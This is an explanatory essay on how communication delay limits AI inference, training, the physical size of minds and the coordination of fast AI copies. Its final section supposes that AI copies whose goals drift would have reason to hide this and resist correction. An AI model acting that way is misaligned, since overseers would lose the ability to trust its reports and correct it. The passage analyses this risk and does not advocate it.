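| 20,000 km (far side of the Earth) | 200 ms | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
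| The Moon, by radio | 2.6 s | 260 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

*Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a single session ran at 848 tokens per second, up from 596 about a month earlier. The chip company Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second, but with a small model of 8 billion weights built permanently into its chip.

Signals between the halves of a human brain take far less time than signals around the world. According to *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, electrical recordings show that signals take roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross between the halves. Estimates from reaction times are only 3 or 4 milliseconds but are less reliable. Two models connected by 3,000 km of fibre would have a delay of 15 milliseconds. At 100 tokens per second, each would write one or two tokens while a message was on its way.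 At 10,000 tokens per second, they would have to be within about 30 km of each other for each to write only one or two tokens in that time.

Brains can reduce delay with thicker nerve fibres, which carry signals faster but take up more space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* gives this extra space as one reason why large brains still have many thin, slow fibres.

### Delay inside a single model

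Delay already limits how fast one model can run. A model has to read its weights from memory to write each token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a chip that takes 7 milliseconds to read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. This limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens per second, although the chip could do the arithmetic for around 10,000.

Engineers get around this by dividing each layer among many chips, which read their shares at the same time. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and none can continue until the others' results arrive. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large group of chips. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, that makes

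80 × 3 × 1.5 = 360 microseconds

of waiting per token. If 128 chips each read 4 terabytes per second, reading the weights takes another 137 microseconds at 8 bits per weight. The total allows about 2,000 tokens per second, and memory ten times as fast would raise this only to about 2,700.

Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms. Better algorithms may already have increased speeds a great deal. Davies and colleagues calculated a maximum of 52 tokens per second for a 671-billion-weight model on eight chips. A year later, Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from a trillion-weight model on a standard eight-chip server, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

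Adding chips eventually makes a model slower. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token:

time = 2Lrt(√N − 1) + W / (NB)

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay between neighbouring chips, N the number of chips, W the size of the weights and B the speed at which one chip reads them. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the exchanges. For the same Llama model at 16 bits per weight, with four exchanges per layer, a delay of 1 microsecond and chips that read 3.35 terabytes per second, the formula gives 156 tokens per second with 8 chips, 236 with 26, and 162 with 100. Erdil calls this version crude. A better network would raise the number of chips at which speed peaks, but there would still be a peak even if chips were free.

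How much a long distance slows a system depends on how often its parts need each other's results. If half of each layer of a model were on the far side of the Earth, the 240 exchanges for each token would take 100 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds in total. If the first 40 layers were here and the last 40 there, each token would need only one trip out and one back, or 200 milliseconds. Two complete copies of the model would have to wait only when one needed a result from the other.

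Training has a similar limit, since each step has to pass through every layer and back, and the steps must happen in order. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) concludes that this limits the size of a training run of fixed duration, however many chips a company buys. The limit is much higher if developers can process more text in each step. In the paper's optimistic scenario, a run that reached the limit would use more energy than the world does in a year.

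### What it costs to move data

Connections between chips in one rack are much faster than connections between data centres. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, each of the 72 chips can send about 7.2 terabits per second to the others, over a thousand times the 2 to 5 gigabits per second between Google DeepMind's four training regions.

Buying more optical modules can close most of that gap. A typical module for links of up to about 120 km carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction and uses roughly 20 watts. Connecting two GB300 racks in different cities at their full internal speed would take about 1,300 modules at each end, which would draw 26 kilowatts, perhaps a fifth of what the rack itself uses. But each signal would still take 500 microseconds to travel 100 km, more than 300 times the delay that Davies and colleagues assume for a whole exchange.

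Occasional transfers need very little energy. At 20 watts per module, sending a bit takes about 100 trillionths of a joule, counting the modules at both ends. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights would take 1,600 joules, which a 1,000-watt heater uses in 1.6 seconds. This leaves out amplifiers and switches along the way, but even several times as much energy would be negligible for a company that merged its copies once a day.

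### How large a mind can be

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out how delay would affect computers the size of planets or larger. Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

which is the number of basic processing steps a part completes while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. A microprocessor of the time had an S of 0.01 or less. A higher S means that each part does more on its own before it can hear from the rest.

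Sandberg notes that the human mind as a whole acts on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds, so he takes that distance as the largest size for a mind that thinks at human speed. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up.

| Speed relative to a human mind | Largest size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 30 km |
| 1 million | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 3 cm |

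He sketched three extreme designs. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km. Uranos is a swarm of computers around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where a signal between two parts takes 11 minutes on average. Chronos is a ball of matter as dense as an atomic nucleus, about 100 km across, whose parts switch about as fast as nuclear reactions occur. Chronos is by far the smallest, but it has the largest S, about 3 × 10²⁰, because its parts switch so quickly compared with the time a signal takes to travel between them. S is about 7 × 10¹⁴ for Uranos and 4 × 10¹⁰ for Zeus.

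Zeus would also consist almost entirely of wiring. Only one link in a hundred is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface. Heat also limits how much data the links can carry. Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where it can radiate only 10 billion watts. Divided among 2.5 × 10³⁹ links, that would let each link carry one bit about every five months, at the minimum energy per bit for that temperature. He expects the system to recover most of this energy, but even with 99.9% recovery, a link could carry only one bit about every four hours. A warmer system could radiate more heat, and Sandberg doesn't claim that Zeus is the best design.

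In his 2025 talk, Millidge similarly estimated that a mind the size of the Earth would take something like seconds per thought, and that a shell around the Sun would have perhaps one thought every few minutes. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, so the first figure is too slow if a thought requires only one crossing. Sandberg's later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a planet-sized system about 25 cycles per second. But if a thought required ten round trips through fibre to the far side of the Earth, it would take two seconds. Either way, Millidge is right that such a mind could think at roughly human speed but not billions of times faster. His figure for the solar shell is a little optimistic, since light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit.

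### Fast minds drifting apart

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* that delay would divide fast minds into separate cultures. A mind a million times faster than a person's would experience a year about every 30 seconds. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jet airliner, and a distant website would take a day or two to respond. Existing cables would also seem to carry data a million times more slowly, although adding cables could compensate for that.

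Cannell's evidence is human history. When news took months to cross a continent, local groups developed new words and beliefs faster than they could spread, so languages split into dialects and then into new languages. He thinks the telegraph, telephone and internet have only recently reversed this tendency. For minds a million times faster than ours, communication delays would be comparable to those of the Roman Empire, relative to thinking speed. At a billion times human speed, they would be comparable to prehistoric delays, and Cannell considers a singleton, a world government or even a modern market unlikely.

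He writes that the core of a mind running at that speed would have to fit inside a desktop computer. He says light travels 3 metres in each second the mind experiences, but 300 million metres divided by a billion is 30 centimetres, so the limit may be tighter.

Rome is an awkward example for him, because one government ruled much of Europe for centuries despite those delays. But Rome wasn't a unified agent, since its generals repeatedly declared themselves emperor. Languages are also a poor model for software, because children learn to speak by imitation and make small changes, whereas a program can compare its copy with the original bit by bit.

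Several readers replied that an AI could wait for an answer, or run more slowly. This would keep it unified, but put it at a disadvantage wherever speed matters. One commenter pointed to electronic markets, where trading machines decide so quickly that they can't usefully consult similar machines more than a few kilometres away. A trading system that waited to hear from a distant part of itself in Tokyo would lose to faster competitors.

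### Acting together without constant contact

A large mind might not need to keep all its parts synchronised. Sandberg points out that people react quickly because fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement, while slower, higher-level ones intervene when necessary. He suggests that a much larger mind could have more such levels, each slower than the one below. In his later essay, groups of processors synchronise closely among themselves and exchange messages with other groups on slower timescales.

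AI systems are well suited to coordinating despite delays. Copies of one model can agree on a plan, separate, and predict fairly well what the others will do, because they would do the same. Google DeepMind's training method already lets distant copies keep working while updates are in transit. Between contacts, the copies would share goals and a way of making decisions, but not their latest information.

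The plan has to cover situations that only one part will encounter, and the parts must still want to follow it when they do. Suppose each token a copy writes has a small, independent chance, ε, of permanently changing its goals. If it writes v tokens per second for T seconds between contacts, the chance that its goals stay the same is about

e^(−εvT)

A copy that writes 10,000 tokens per second and reports back once a day writes 864 million tokens between reports. If ε is the chance that writing any one token changes the copy's goals, ε must be below about one in 86 billion for there to be a 99% chance that its goals are unchanged when it reports back. For a 99% chance that none of a thousand such copies has changed, ε must be below about one in 86 trillion. Doubling either the writing speed or the time between reports halves the maximum ε.

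Real changes wouldn't be independent or equally likely at every token. Regularly resetting the copies would also stop changes from accumulating, but it would erase what they had learned. Regular contact can repair small changes only if the altered copy reports honestly and accepts correction, and a copy whose goals have changed has a reason to do neither.

Millidge gives the example of a mind that wants to settle Alpha Centauri, where sending a question and getting an answer would take nearly nine years. The mind would have to send a successor and trust it to keep the same goals. He therefore thinks that how far one set of goals can spread depends on how well AIs can align other AIs, and that a mind might decide not to send a successor it expected to change too much.
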